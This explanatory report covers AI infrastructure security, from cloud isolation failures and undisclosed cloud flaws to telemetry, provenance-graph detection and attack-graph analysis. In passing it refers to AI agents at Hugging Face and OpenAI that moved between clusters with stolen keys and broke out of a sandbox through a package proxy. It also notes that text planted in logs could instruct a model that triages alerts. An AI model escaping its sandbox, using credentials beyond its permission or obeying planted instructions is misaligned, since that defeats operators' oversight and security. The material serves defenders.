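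Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month because the first complaints looked like normal variation. The company says each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Its evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September and finished on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. If this had been a security flaw, some machines would have stayed vulnerable for up to two weeks after the first were fixed.

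According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), outside observers pointed to the difficulty of running a service on three hardware platforms. That difficulty is only part of the explanation, since two of the three bugs affected TPU servers. Faults that overlapped in time may have confused the engineers as much as the variety of chips did.

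The case shows only that a company that controls its own serving software, and requires the same quality on every platform, can still need weeks to trace scattered symptoms to a few causes. Several companies that each hold part of the data would presumably need longer. But the three bugs were not a chain, because none depended on another. Slightly worse answers are also a much more ambiguous sign of trouble than, say, a new administrator account, and no intruder was trying to stay hidden. The postmortem therefore doesn't show how long an attacker would go unnoticed at Anthropic.

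### Who is responsible, and who may test

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work between them, which the industry calls shared responsibility. A provider that rents out whole servers typically secures the building, hardware, firmware and network, and the customer secures everything from the operating system up. With managed Kubernetes, the provider also runs the control plane. With a hosted model, the customer is responsible for little more than its own keys, data and applications. Smaller GPU clouds may offer only whole servers. The chief executive of Civo, a competing provider, says in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that they can give customers access and then leave them on their own.

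This division works if each party knows where its duties end, but an AI service often involves more than two parties. Nanos and colleagues describe a GPU cloud that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. The provider made its customers share machines and parts of the control plane, against the advice in vCluster's documentation. The provider also ran software that was more than two years out of date, did not block network traffic between customers by default, and left the program that manages each machine for Kubernetes reachable from the internet. The testers saw three ways to combine these weaknesses and run code in another customer's environment. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two of their own accounts. The provider fixed the problems, but only after several reminders over a few months.

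Another customer on those machines sold access to open models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and might have altered the answers, which coding agents sometimes execute without asking for approval. Those users were buying from the model company and had no obvious way to learn who owned the machines or how the owner had configured vCluster. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) blames the provider for ignoring the software maker's explicit recommendations. This seems fair but incomplete, because the software allowed the unsafe configuration.

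Default settings can also be wrong for a server whose administrator doesn't own it. Nvidia's BlueField network cards contain a small computer that GPU clouds use to keep customers' traffic apart. By default, the server's administrator can access this computer. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but when a GPU cloud rents out a whole server, the administrator is the customer. Nvidia offers a stricter mode that blocks this access, but the provider has to turn it on. In early checks at a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the customer could still reach the card's computer. Reinstalling the server does not reset the card, so an altered card could pass to the next customer, as the altered firmware did in Eclypsium's test at IBM.

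The largest AI developers respond by renting whole clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, they generally give the operator only read access to its own systems. This protects the developer against a dishonest or compromised operator. It probably also limits what the operator can do about an intruder, even though the developer still depends on the operator for much of the firmware and network.

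Testing the whole route could reveal these problems, but few people have permission to do it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish rules for outside researchers, including safe-harbour terms that protect those who comply from legal action. Nanos and colleagues know of only one GPU cloud, Together, that pays for reports of flaws. DigitalOcean, a general cloud provider that also rents out GPUs, says its programme paid more than $63,000 in the past year. Google's cloud programme paid about $3.6 million in a year, according to *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a March 2026 policy brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

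Each company's testing rules cover only its own systems. A tester who wants to follow a credential from one company into another needs permission from both, and from any customer whose data might be exposed. The SemiAnalysis testers stopped when they saw other customers' host names, and the Wiz researchers at SAP stopped when they reached the keys to other clouds. Both groups were right to stop, but such limits mean that the step between companies, which matters most for a long chain, usually goes untested.

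Customers who cannot test a provider have few comparisons to consult. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 GPU clouds in an earlier edition of the SemiAnalysis survey. ABI Research's *Neocloud Providers* ranks 14, with security and compliance as one of a dozen criteria, so a provider could make up for weak isolation with low prices or a fast network. The overall SemiAnalysis rating is also a poor guide to security, since Azure received the second-highest rating despite an outdated driver. When CoreWeave announced in September 2026 that it had again received the top rating, its press release covered speed and reliability but not isolation between customers.

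The 2026 security tests are the most useful comparison, though they have limits. Nanos and colleagues leave most providers unnamed, and an outdated version does not prove that an attack would work. The providers also supplied the clusters, and one said it had rushed to hand over machines that weren't ready for production. Still, the results are consistent with a prominent customer's experience. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had found only one GPU cloud with safeguards strong enough to consider for customers' workloads, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*. CoreWeave and Nebius dispute the general picture and point to their security controls in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*, but a list of controls doesn't show how a provider has configured them.

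### Flaws without a public number

Customers mainly use CVE numbers to learn that they need to update something. When a cloud provider fixes a flaw in its own service, customers have nothing to install, and for years providers generally did not assign these flaws CVE numbers. An expert quoted by TechTarget says vendors have no obligation to disclose the details of a bug, in the cloud or elsewhere.

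Cloud providers have become better at assigning CVE numbers to flaws in their services. Microsoft began doing so for critical cloud flaws in June 2024 and Google followed later that year, while Amazon also assigns numbers for its cloud products, according to SecurityWeek. Google Cloud has also numbered a flaw that it rated "high" rather than critical, CVE-2026-4644, which let a logged-in attacker take over a customer's project by attaching a service account without authorization. Google fixed it on 11 December 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything.

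But the Atlantic Council notes that critical flaws are only a subset, and that the providers themselves decide which flaws belong to it. The missing flaws are likely to be those that seem minor on their own, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for chains. Severity scores have the same problem. The gap also affects CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which many defenders use to decide what to repair first, because a flaw without a CVE number cannot enter it. The catalogue had 1,551 entries in March 2026, out of about 339,000 in the main US database. Security Point Break (2026) reports that CISA did add one numbered flaw, CVE-2025-24989 in Microsoft's Power Pages website service, after attackers exploited it.

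Researchers and providers can also disagree about whether a flaw exists. In *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*, the researcher Justin O'Leary says that Microsoft rejected his report because an attacker would already need administrator access. He replies that the attack grants access to the cluster without requiring it first. By his account, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, validated the flaw in April 2026, and Microsoft staff then advised MITRE against giving it a CVE number. The public evidence comes mostly from O'Leary, so it does not settle who is right. The two sides disagree about a precondition, namely the access an attacker needs before using the flaw. The flaw is a dangerous early step in a chain if O'Leary is right, but if Microsoft is right, an attacker who can use it already has most of what it offers.

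An attack graph can include only steps that its author knows about. Suppose a real chain runs from s₁ to s₂ to s₃, and s₂ is a flaw in a cloud service that the provider has not disclosed. The graph will contain s₁ leading nowhere and s₃ with a precondition that no attacker seems able to meet, so the defender may reasonably postpone fixing both.

Providers have a partial answer to this. Once they have repaired s₂, the chain is broken and an up-to-date graph should leave the step out. While the flaw is still open, a public number could help attackers more than customers. That is a good reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the number forever. Customers need to know what was possible last year if they are investigating a strange login from that time, and how often such flaws occur if they are choosing a provider. Another provider may also have the same flaw. The Atlantic Council finds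 no mechanism for identifying flaws that several clouds share, and cites research showing that independently developed services can have similar flaws because they use the same open-source code or similar designs. The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database, a volunteer catalogue supported by Wiz, collects publicly known cases but cannot make providers contribute.

### When diversity stops an attack

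Mixed infrastructure also has a security advantage. An attack on Nvidia's driver fails on a TPU, and a stolen Azure password normally doesn't work on Amazon's cloud. Whether this advantage outweighs the added confusion depends largely on what the attacker wants.

Suppose a company runs n platforms, and each independently has a probability p of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can use. The attacker's chance of getting into at least one platform is

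1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

while the chance of getting into all of them is pⁿ. With p = 0.1, a company with one platform faces a 10% risk in both cases. With four platforms, the chance of at least one breach rises to 34%, and the chance of a breach on every platform falls to 0.01%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for real AI platforms.

An attacker who wants to steal model weights needs only one copy, so storing the same weights on four platforms makes theft easier. But an attacker who wants to shut down a service everywhere, or change every customer's answers, has to succeed on all four, so diversity is a strong defence against these attacks. Diversity also helps when an attacker has to get through several platforms in sequence. If serving and storage run on different systems, an intruder who has taken over the serving system needs a new technique to break into storage.

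The calculation assumes that the platforms fail independently, which is often false. Let q be the probability that a component common to all platforms contains a usable flaw. The chance of a breach everywhere becomes

q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

If q is only 0.05, this is about 5%, or 500 times the earlier figure. One shared component therefore removes most of the protection, while the company still has to maintain four sets of drivers and settings. That component could plausibly be a common gateway, a package that every platform installs, code that developers copied from one inference engine to another, or orchestration software with authority in every cloud. A stolen credential for such orchestration software works no matter which chips each cloud uses. At Hugging Face, the agents moved between clusters with valid keys, so different accelerators would not have slowed them down.

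Anthropic's postmortem contains some evidence that mixed infrastructure can contain faults. The two TPU bugs did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, whereas the routing bug affected both platforms and Anthropic's own service, at very different rates. Anthropic does not explain why the TPU bugs did not affect the third-party platforms. Google also offers TPUs, so the reason may have been separate deployment rather than different hardware. The LiteLLM compromise is closer to a security test. Some users were protected because they had pinned older versions, so the version differences that make an inventory harder to keep also limited the damage.

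A developer can get more of the benefit by separating the platforms' credentials, update systems and control planes, and by keeping its most valuable weights on as few platforms as possible. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes a shared pool of computing power attractive, because some jobs can then run only on certain chips.

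## Detecting a chain while it is under way

An attacker who exploits a flaw that no inventory lists must still take actions such as starting a program, reading a file, logging in or moving data. Machines, networks and cloud services record many of these actions in their logs and measurements, known as telemetry, so a defender can catch a chain without knowing its flaws in advance. This is difficult because most steps look ordinary on their own, and different teams or companies hold the records.

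### What each layer records

| Source | What it records | Steps it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Requests, errors, logins and jobs in one program | Malformed requests to an inference engine, a job from an unfamiliar user | What an intruder does outside that program |
| Control-plane audit logs | Which identity asked a cluster or cloud to do what | Reading of secrets, a new privileged pod, a new administrator | Commands inside a running container |
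| System calls | Programs' requests to the operating system | Reading of a credential file, many container escapes | Use of a stolen key on another system |
| GPU counters | Utilization, memory use, temperature, power, errors | Unauthorized computing, a burst of memory errors | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Network flows | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Scanning, contact with an unfamiliar server, bulk copying | The contents of encrypted traffic |
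| Power draw | Electricity that a server or rack uses | Heavy computing on a machine that should be idle | What the machine is computing |

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends pairing host records with control-plane records to detect attacks like the one on Hugging Face. A sensor on the host can show a program collecting keys. The Kubernetes audit log can then show someone using such a key to list secrets or start a privileged pod, and CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests to its services, can show the first use of a key from a new place. Neither kind of record proves much alone, because programs routinely read their own keys and administrators list secrets as part of their job.

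Some steps leave their clearest traces in the application. According to Wiz, attackers in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign submitted jobs to exposed Ray clusters, then used Ray's own scheduler to run malware on every machine without any further exploit. A defender would have needed Ray's list of jobs to see this, because a Kubernetes audit log would probably have contained little about it. Ray was already running on those machines and only had to assign them new work.

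### Joining records from different systems

The most useful link between two records is a common identity, such as an account name or a key identifier. But identities change along a chain. An intruder may exchange a pod's token for a machine's cloud role, after which the cloud logs only the role. Defenders therefore need to keep records of these exchanges to connect the activity before and after each one.

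Attackers can also deliberately spread their work over several identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a mining campaign that the security company Group-IB identified in May 2026. The operators entered through a trusted third party and gained root, then acted as several ordinary users because activity by root triggers more alerts. A responder who cleaned up only the root account would have seen the malware return from the other accounts.

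On a single machine, process ancestry is often a better link. The operating system records which program started which, so a defender can trace a command back through its parent processes. A shell is routine if an engineer opened it after logging in, but suspicious if its parent is an inference engine, which rarely needs to open one.

Joining records also requires clocks that agree. If every clock is within ε seconds of the true time, a defender can be sure that event a happened before event b only if their recorded times satisfy

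t_b − t_a > 2ε.

If clocks are accurate to within one second, the order of two events is certain only when their timestamps are more than two seconds apart. This is precise enough to track most human intruders, but a program can take several steps in that time. Larger discrepancies often have simpler causes, such as a log kept in local time or two teams using the same phrase for different events. Hugging Face and OpenAI give times more than four hours apart for when the agents first ran code in the outside sandbox.

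### Three alerts and one credential

In the earlier hypothetical, a customer steals a company's unreleased model by taking over a serving container, using the container's health-reporting credential to start a job in an evaluation cluster in another cloud, and reading the model from the registry. Suppose each system raises a low-priority alert.

| Time (UTC) | System | Alert | Identity in the record | Innocent explanation |
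|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Serving host | The serving program opened a shell, which read a credential file | Health-reporting credential | An engineer was debugging |
| 14:09 | Evaluation cluster | A credential started a job for the first time | Health-reporting credential, job 7731 | Somebody added new automation |
| 14:31 | Registry | A job read a model outside the evaluation schedule | Job 7731 | An evaluator repeated a test |

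Each team could reasonably close its own alert. The registry's record doesn't contain the credential, but the evaluation cluster's audit log connects the credential to job 7731. A defender who joins the records sees that someone used a credential for reporting health to start a job in another company's cloud and obtain the most valuable file in the registry, all within 29 minutes of a shell opening in a serving container. None of the innocent explanations covers all three events. If an automatic rule joins the alerts from the serving host and the evaluation cluster as they arrive, responders have 22 minutes to revoke the credential before the theft.

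Whether such a rule is usable depends on how often harmless alerts match by accident. Suppose harmless activity causes a, b and c alerts a day in the three systems, spread evenly over K credentials and independent of each other. For each registry alert, the rule looks back over a window of w days for matching alerts from the other two systems. The expected number of accidental matches a day is

a × b × c × w² / K².

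With 200, 50 and 30 alerts a day, 2,000 credentials and a one-hour window, the rule produces one accidental match about every 21 years. But an attacker may wait longer than an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents ran a command on a worker about eleven and a half hours after reading a worker's files. Widening the window to 12 hours multiplies the accidental matches by 144, to one every 53 days, which is still manageable.

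The assumption that alerts are spread evenly across accounts is weaker. If one busy deployment account causes half of the alerts in each system, it alone produces about 65 accidental matches a day with the one-hour window. Staff would soon exempt that account from the rule. But deployment accounts tend to have broad permissions, and the attackers at the cryptocurrency exchange that Unit 42 studied used such an account. Elastic considers rules that detect sequences of events easier to evade than rules that detect a single durable outcome, such as a worker process collecting credentials. It advises keeping alerts for those outcomes on even for approved programs. A company probably needs both kinds of rule.

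### Causal graphs

A causal graph, which researchers usually call a provenance graph, extends process ancestry by adding files and network connections as nodes alongside processes. Its edges are events, such as one process starting another or reading a file. An analyst can follow the edges backwards from a suspicious node to find how the intruder got in, and forwards to find what else the intruder may have affected.

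Researchers have built detectors that learn what a normal graph looks like and flag departures from it. Some judge each node and tend to react to anything new, including software updates. Others judge each edge and can miss a compromised program that performs only common actions. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a detector called ProvFusion. It scores each node by how unusual its name or command line is, how unusual its position in the graph is, and how improbable its interactions are. It then combines these into seven scores and takes a vote among them to decide whether to flag the node.

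The team tested ProvFusion on recordings of staged attacks from two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency. On six datasets from the Transparent Computing programme, ProvFusion averaged 24.8 correctly flagged nodes and 6.2 wrongly flagged ones, so about four in five flags were right. The next-best detector averaged 7.2 correct flags and 136.5 wrong ones, so about one in 20 was right. ProvFusion detected 13 of the 14 attacks and the next-best detector 12, so the improvement is mainly that analysts have fewer false leads to follow. On three machines from the other programme, OpTC, ProvFusion averaged 7 correct flags and 13 wrong ones, while older detectors that judge nodes produced tens of thousands of false flags or more.

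These are good results on a narrow set of tests. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), all existing detectors of this kind had used one or more of the same DARPA collections. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that scores on such data may reflect accidents of how the logs were collected and the graph was built. The recordings also date from 2018 to 2020 and come from ordinary computers, which behave differently from a GPU cluster.

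*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five older detectors on data from a large technology company. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. On a Windows test machine the five averaged 87%, but this fell to 60% when they had learned normal behaviour from a different machine. On a Linux cloud machine they averaged 51%, even though they had learned from that same machine. The Linux result matters more here because AI clusters mostly run Linux. The 51% comes from one stealthy attack that did little except install a backdoor, but the detectors also averaged only 61% on a real mining attack.

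A detector can have a high AUC and still be impractical. On the Windows machine, a detector called Kairos had an AUC of 94% and found 42 of the 44 malicious nodes, but it also flagged 2,821 harmless ones. An analyst would have to inspect about 68 flagged nodes for each malicious one. Orthrus, which had an AUC of 97%, raised only about three false flags but found just one malicious node. That might be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst would still have to find the rest of the attack.

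With no attack under way, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of activity on machines whose normal use kept changing. An AI research cluster, where people run new code every day, would probably cause the same problem. Xiao and colleagues propose a filtering method that reduced the false alarm rate from about 25% to 10% and cut manual work by two thirds. They did not test ProvFusion, so its performance under these conditions is unknown.

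The graph's size is the other obstacle. A machine that records 1,000 events a second adds 86 million edges a day, and 10,000 such machines add 864 billion. ProvFusion merges repeated events between the same two nodes, which greatly reduces the number of edges and didn't make detection worse in its developers' tests. But merging doesn't help with long-running programs. If an inference engine handles 10,000 requests and then writes a suspicious file, the graph connects the file to all 10,000 requests. The graph is accurate, but an analyst can't use it to tell which request was the attacker's. Engineers can make the program mark where each request begins and ends, though this is harder for inference engines because they process many users' requests together.

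### When telemetry is false or missing

ProvFusion's developers assume that the operating system and the recording software are trustworthy. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion in which neither was. In late October 2026, Elastic's researchers observed a group they call REF3364, which entered through an exposed Ray job agent, obtained root and mined cryptocurrency. The group installed a modified version of the Nvidia library that monitoring tools use to read a GPU's condition. Those tools then reported 0% utilization and random values for temperature (36 to 46 °C) and power (100 to 200 watts).

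The group also installed a rootkit, software that alters the operating system to conceal an intruder. It hid selected processes, files and network connections, and reloaded whenever the machine started. The machine's GPU readings and its lists of processes and connections were therefore all unreliable, and comparing them would have made the defender more confident in a false picture.

A useful comparison needs a source that the intruder does not control. Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 700 watts at full load. Together they would draw 5,600 watts, but the false readings would add up to between 800 and 1,600. A meter on the rack's power supply would show at least 4,000 watts more than the server's own readings account for. Random readings may also be detectable over time, because a real chip warms up and cools down gradually.

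Network records from outside the machine can serve the same purpose. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports on a campaign that Black Lotus Labs found in its network data. In early June, its researchers saw a compromised device contact an unfamiliar server and soon begin scanning for other victims. They followed such contacts and identified more than 3,400 infected servers, most of which appeared to run vulnerable AI software such as LiteLLM. The malware they analysed targeted the function affected by CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM command flaw.

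The attacker changed the controlling server's address 11 times, so a fixed list of blocked addresses would have gone out of date. The pattern of contact followed by scanning was harder to hide. But the campaign had been running since April, so detection through this independent source took weeks.

An intruder may also find it easier to stop telemetry than to falsify it. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes GPU counters for monitoring systems to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that between March and May 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet without a login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organizations and contained more than 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million.

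About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered functions for studying the exporter's performance. Some of these functions keep a request open for as long as the caller specifies. An outsider could send enough requests at once to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, which would stop the operator from monitoring the GPUs and might slow other work on the machine. Lava's researchers at first blamed careless operators, then reproduced the behaviour with Nvidia's official container.

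Nvidia published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July, with a severity score of 8.2, and recommends updating to version 4.8.2 or later. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists no known exploitation, but that assessment dates from the day of publication.

The flaw could help with other steps in a chain, although it does not let an attacker run code. The counters reveal which GPUs a server has and when they are busy, so an attacker can choose a target and a quiet moment. The researchers also found 12,096 public instances of Node Exporter, a tool that monitors the rest of the server. These exposed details of network cards and, on some machines, operating-system versions, which an attacker can match to known flaws. If the attacker then crashed the GPU monitoring before the next step, the defender would lose one source of information. A monitoring system should therefore raise an alert when readings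 are missing.

Using another maker's chips does not necessarily avoid the problem. AMD has confirmed that its own metrics exporter was reachable over the network without authentication by default.

Defenders can protect logs by copying them immediately to a system that the monitored machine cannot alter. Group-IB recommends this because the operators in its mining case stopped logging services and changed authentication records. The copies preserve what the machine recorded before the intruder gained control. The intruder can still falsify later records, so defenders also need outside measurements or attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the software a machine is running.

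### Records that defenders do not have

Defenders can connect two alerts only if they still have records of both. At OpenAI, agents first reached the internet through the package proxy on 26 May, 44 days before they took over the outside sandbox. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost that first warning before the main attack began.

Storing every event is expensive, though. At 200 bytes per event, the 10,000 machines in the earlier calculation would produce about 173 terabytes a day. Control-plane logs are much smaller, and they record the identity exchanges that link the steps of a chain. A sensible compromise is to keep control-plane logs for a year or more and detailed system calls for a few weeks.

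On shared machines, privacy limits what defenders can see. A provider may notice one tenant acting suspiciously on a machine that also runs another tenant's model, but it can't simply give the second tenant the first one's logs. It could tell the second tenant that an incident occurred on the machine, and when, without identifying the first. Even that may reveal something about how the provider places workloads, and the provider may hesitate to send a warning before it is sure.

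The provider usually owns the sources that would best expose falsified GPU readings. Someone who rents a virtual machine normally cannot read the rack's power meter, the network switches or the management controller. A customer of a hosted model sees even less, usually only its own requests and account activity. The provider may see that a server is using a lot of power without knowing whether the customer intended it. The provider and customer could notice the discrepancy by comparing what they know, but someone has to arrange this before an attack.

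Responsibility for the monitoring software can be just as unclear. According to Help Net Security, Lava's researchers found 71 exposed DCGM Exporter hosts associated with the GPU cloud Voltage Park, which confirmed that its customers had deployed all of them. Voltage Park could warn those customers, but it had not installed the software itself.

### Sorting alerts with language models

Adding sources usually adds alerts, and analysts who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that even accurate detection can make this worse. A detector may correctly flag many individual nodes, but an analyst still has to work out how they are related.

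Several security products now use language models to detect attack chains. Elastic says that its Attack Discovery feature can turn thousands of scattered alerts into a few attack chains. To demonstrate it, the company replayed the Hugging Face intrusion using public descriptions and mock data. The replay shows that a model can reconstruct a known attack from suitable data, but it did not measure how often the model would miss an unfamiliar attack, or combine unrelated events into a convincing false one, in a real company's alerts.

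Elastic also advertises that its own security team cut triage, the first sorting of an alert, from 30 minutes to under three. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and faster triage is an improvement only if it is at least as accurate as before. Hugging Face's use of language models to decode logs is better evidence of practical value, but its staff were reconstructing an attack they already knew about.

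Language models that review alerts can be manipulated, because attackers write some of the text in the logs. A file name or a field in a request could contain instructions to mark an alert as harmless. It is safer to let a model group alerts and raise their priority than to let it close them without review. Before buying a product that uses a model this way, a company can mix alerts from a harmless simulated attack into several weeks of its own alerts and count how many of the added alerts the model dismisses.

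## Modelling the whole system with attack graphs

A rule that joins alerts can detect only a sequence of steps that somebody has already thought of. Attack graphs are a systematic way to find these sequences. A defender can build one before any attack, find the paths that lead to a valuable target and block them. Jha, Sheyner and Wing point out in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that the graph also helps during an attack. If successive alerts match one path, the rest of that path suggests what the intruder may do next.

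### Facts, rules and a goal

An attack graph starts from a set of facts, F₀, that hold before the attack. They include software versions, network connections, permissions and the attacker's own starting capabilities. A set of rules, R, describes what an attacker can do with those facts. Each rule has the form

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₖ → q,

where p₁ to pₖ are the preconditions, q is the postcondition and ∧ means "and". The goal, g, is a fact that the defender wants to remain false, such as "the attacker can change the next model".

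To find out whether g can become true, a program applies every rule whose preconditions all hold, adds the resulting facts and repeats:

Fᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ ∪ {q : R contains a rule for q whose preconditions are all in Fᵢ}.

It stops when a round adds nothing new. The attacker can reach the goal if the final set contains g.

The graph records how each fact came about, with one node for every fact and one for every use of a rule. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) call this a logical attack graph in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*. A defender can disable a rule node by removing any one of the facts that lead into it, because the rule requires all of them. To remove a derived fact, the defender has to disable every rule node that leads into it, because any one of them is enough to derive it.

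### From whiteboards to MulVAL

Red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission, used to draw attack graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner et al., 2002) automated the work using model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and reports any that break a stated requirement.

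Jha and colleagues applied this method to a small network with a firewall, an intrusion detection system, two target machines and four kinds of attack. They checked whether an outsider could gain root on the database machine without setting off an alarm. The tool found several ways to do this, all of which used a flaw in a remote-login service. Without that flaw, the intruder could still take over the database but would be detected. Fixing a flaw can therefore be worthwhile even if attackers can still reach their goal.

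Each node in these graphs describes the entire network at one moment, including every service and all the attacker's privileges. With two more machines and four more kinds of attack, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik report in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that this run took two hours and used 229 bits to describe a state, which allows about 9 × 10⁶⁸ combinations. The attacker can reach only a tiny fraction of them, but the number of reachable states still grows exponentially. Much of the growth is repetition, since ten independent steps can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

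Ammann and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that no attack step destroys another's precondition. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, and each fact changes from false to true at most once. With A possible facts and E possible attack steps, the calculation takes at most A rounds of at most A × E checks each, so the work grows no faster than A² × E. The 229-bit example needs at most 229 nodes.

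The monotonicity assumption is sometimes false. In Jha and colleagues' network, the attack on the remote-login service also shuts that service down. Ammann and colleagues discuss an attack that uses up a network port and another that repairs the flaw it has just exploited, and argue that a clever attacker can work around both. They do not model the possibility that a step gets the attacker caught. Expiring cloud credentials are a harder case because, if a step needs two credentials at once, the graph will show a path even if the first always expires before an attacker can get the second.

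*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) presents a tool that uses similar reasoning and can read the output of ordinary vulnerability scanners. The tool expresses facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Its 24 original rules describe general attack methods, such as exploiting a flaw in a reachable service to run code. A newly discovered vulnerability is added as a fact, so the rules seldom need to change.

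MulVAL's original rules left out flaws that only disclose or alter information, because the vulnerability database it used did not specify what an attacker could learn or change. This gap is serious for AI systems, since the Triton and vLLM chains both begin with an overly detailed error message, and the first loader flaw at Hugging Face only disclosed files. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) describes many rules that researchers have since added, but a graph still covers only the attack methods for which somebody has written a rule.

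The 2006 logical graphs made the method practical for larger networks. The rule that takes the most computation covers an attacker moving from one machine to another. The program has to check every pair of machines, so for N machines the number of derivation steps grows as N². Building the graph then takes time proportional to N² log N, because the program looks up each node in a table. For comparison, Ou and colleagues ran the model-checking tool on ten machines with five flaws each, which took about 15 minutes and produced ten million edges. Their own program handled 1,000 fully connected machines on a desktop computer, using almost all of its 1 GB of memory. The networks were simulated, and the worst-case running time grew somewhat faster than N².

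At that rate, 10,000 fully connected machines would need roughly 100 GB, which a single modern server can hold. Defenders can also shrink the graph by treating supposedly identical machines as one node, but they would miss the one server with an outdated driver. Even a compact graph can contain an enormous number of paths. The team ran into exponential growth on a real network of 20 machines when it used an earlier version of MulVAL to list paths one by one.

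### Two paths to the next model

A hypothetical company serves its models from a cluster in cloud A and trains them in cloud B. The serving cluster can write to the company's model registry because it stores compressed versions of the models there. The build system, which packages the company's software, has its own credential for the registry. The training cluster starts each new run from an existing model, which it loads from the registry without checking for a signature. An attacker wants to tamper with the next model.

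| Label | Starting fact | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Outsiders can send requests to the serving cluster | Serving team |
| F2 | A flaw in the serving software lets a request run code | Serving team, from an advisory |
| F3 | The serving cluster can write to the registry | Registry team |
| F4 | The attacker can publish new versions of an outside package | The package's developers, if they notice |
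| F5 | The build system installs the newest version of that package | Build team |
| F6 | The build system can write to the registry | Registry team |
| F7 | Training starts from a model in the registry | Training team |
| F8 | The training cluster accepts unsigned models | Training team |

The example needs four rules:

- R1: An attacker who can reach a service with a code-execution flaw can run code there.
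- R2: An attacker who controls a package can run code on a system that installs it.
- R3: An attacker who runs code on a system can use that system's permissions.
- R4: An attacker who can write to the registry can tamper with the next model, if training starts from a registry model and accepts unsigned ones.

In the first round, R1 combines F1 and F2 and gives the attacker code in the serving cluster. R2 combines F4 and F5 and gives the attacker code in the build system. In the second round, R3 turns each of these into write access to the registry, using F3 for the serving cluster and F6 for the build system. In the third, R4 combines that write access with F7 and F8, and the attacker reaches the goal. The two paths are:

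outsider → serving cluster → registry → next model

outside package → build system → registry → next model

Removing the serving cluster's write permission blocks only one path, and so does pinning the package. R4 is on both paths, so it is the choke point. If the training cluster rejects models without a valid signature, F8 becomes false and neither path reaches the goal. The alternative is to make one fix on each path, which requires two teams to act.

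This result depends on who holds the signing key. If the build system both signs and uploads models, an intruder there can sign the altered file. The graph then needs another rule for signed models, which reopens the path through the build system. This arrangement is plausible, since LiteLLM kept its publishing keys in the same environment as the scanner that probably stole them.

### Cuts and the smallest set of fixes

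A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves no path to the goal, and a minimum cut is the smallest such set. In the original example, R4 alone is a minimum cut. If each step needs only one earlier step and each fix removes exactly one step, standard network-flow algorithms find a minimum cut quickly, even in a very large graph.

Real fixes are less tidy. Updating Nvidia's Container Toolkit across a fleet removes one step on every machine, while a single step may have several possible fixes. For each path i, let Pᵢ be the set of fixes that would block it. The defender needs the smallest set S such that

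S ∩ Pᵢ ≠ ∅ for every path i.

Jha and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of attack steps to remove is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Choosing the fewest fixes is also a hitting set problem. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

To check a proposed set of fixes, a program deletes the steps they would remove and looks for a remaining attack path, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 candidate fixes, but 60 fixes have about 10¹⁸ combinations, so the defender needs an approximation.

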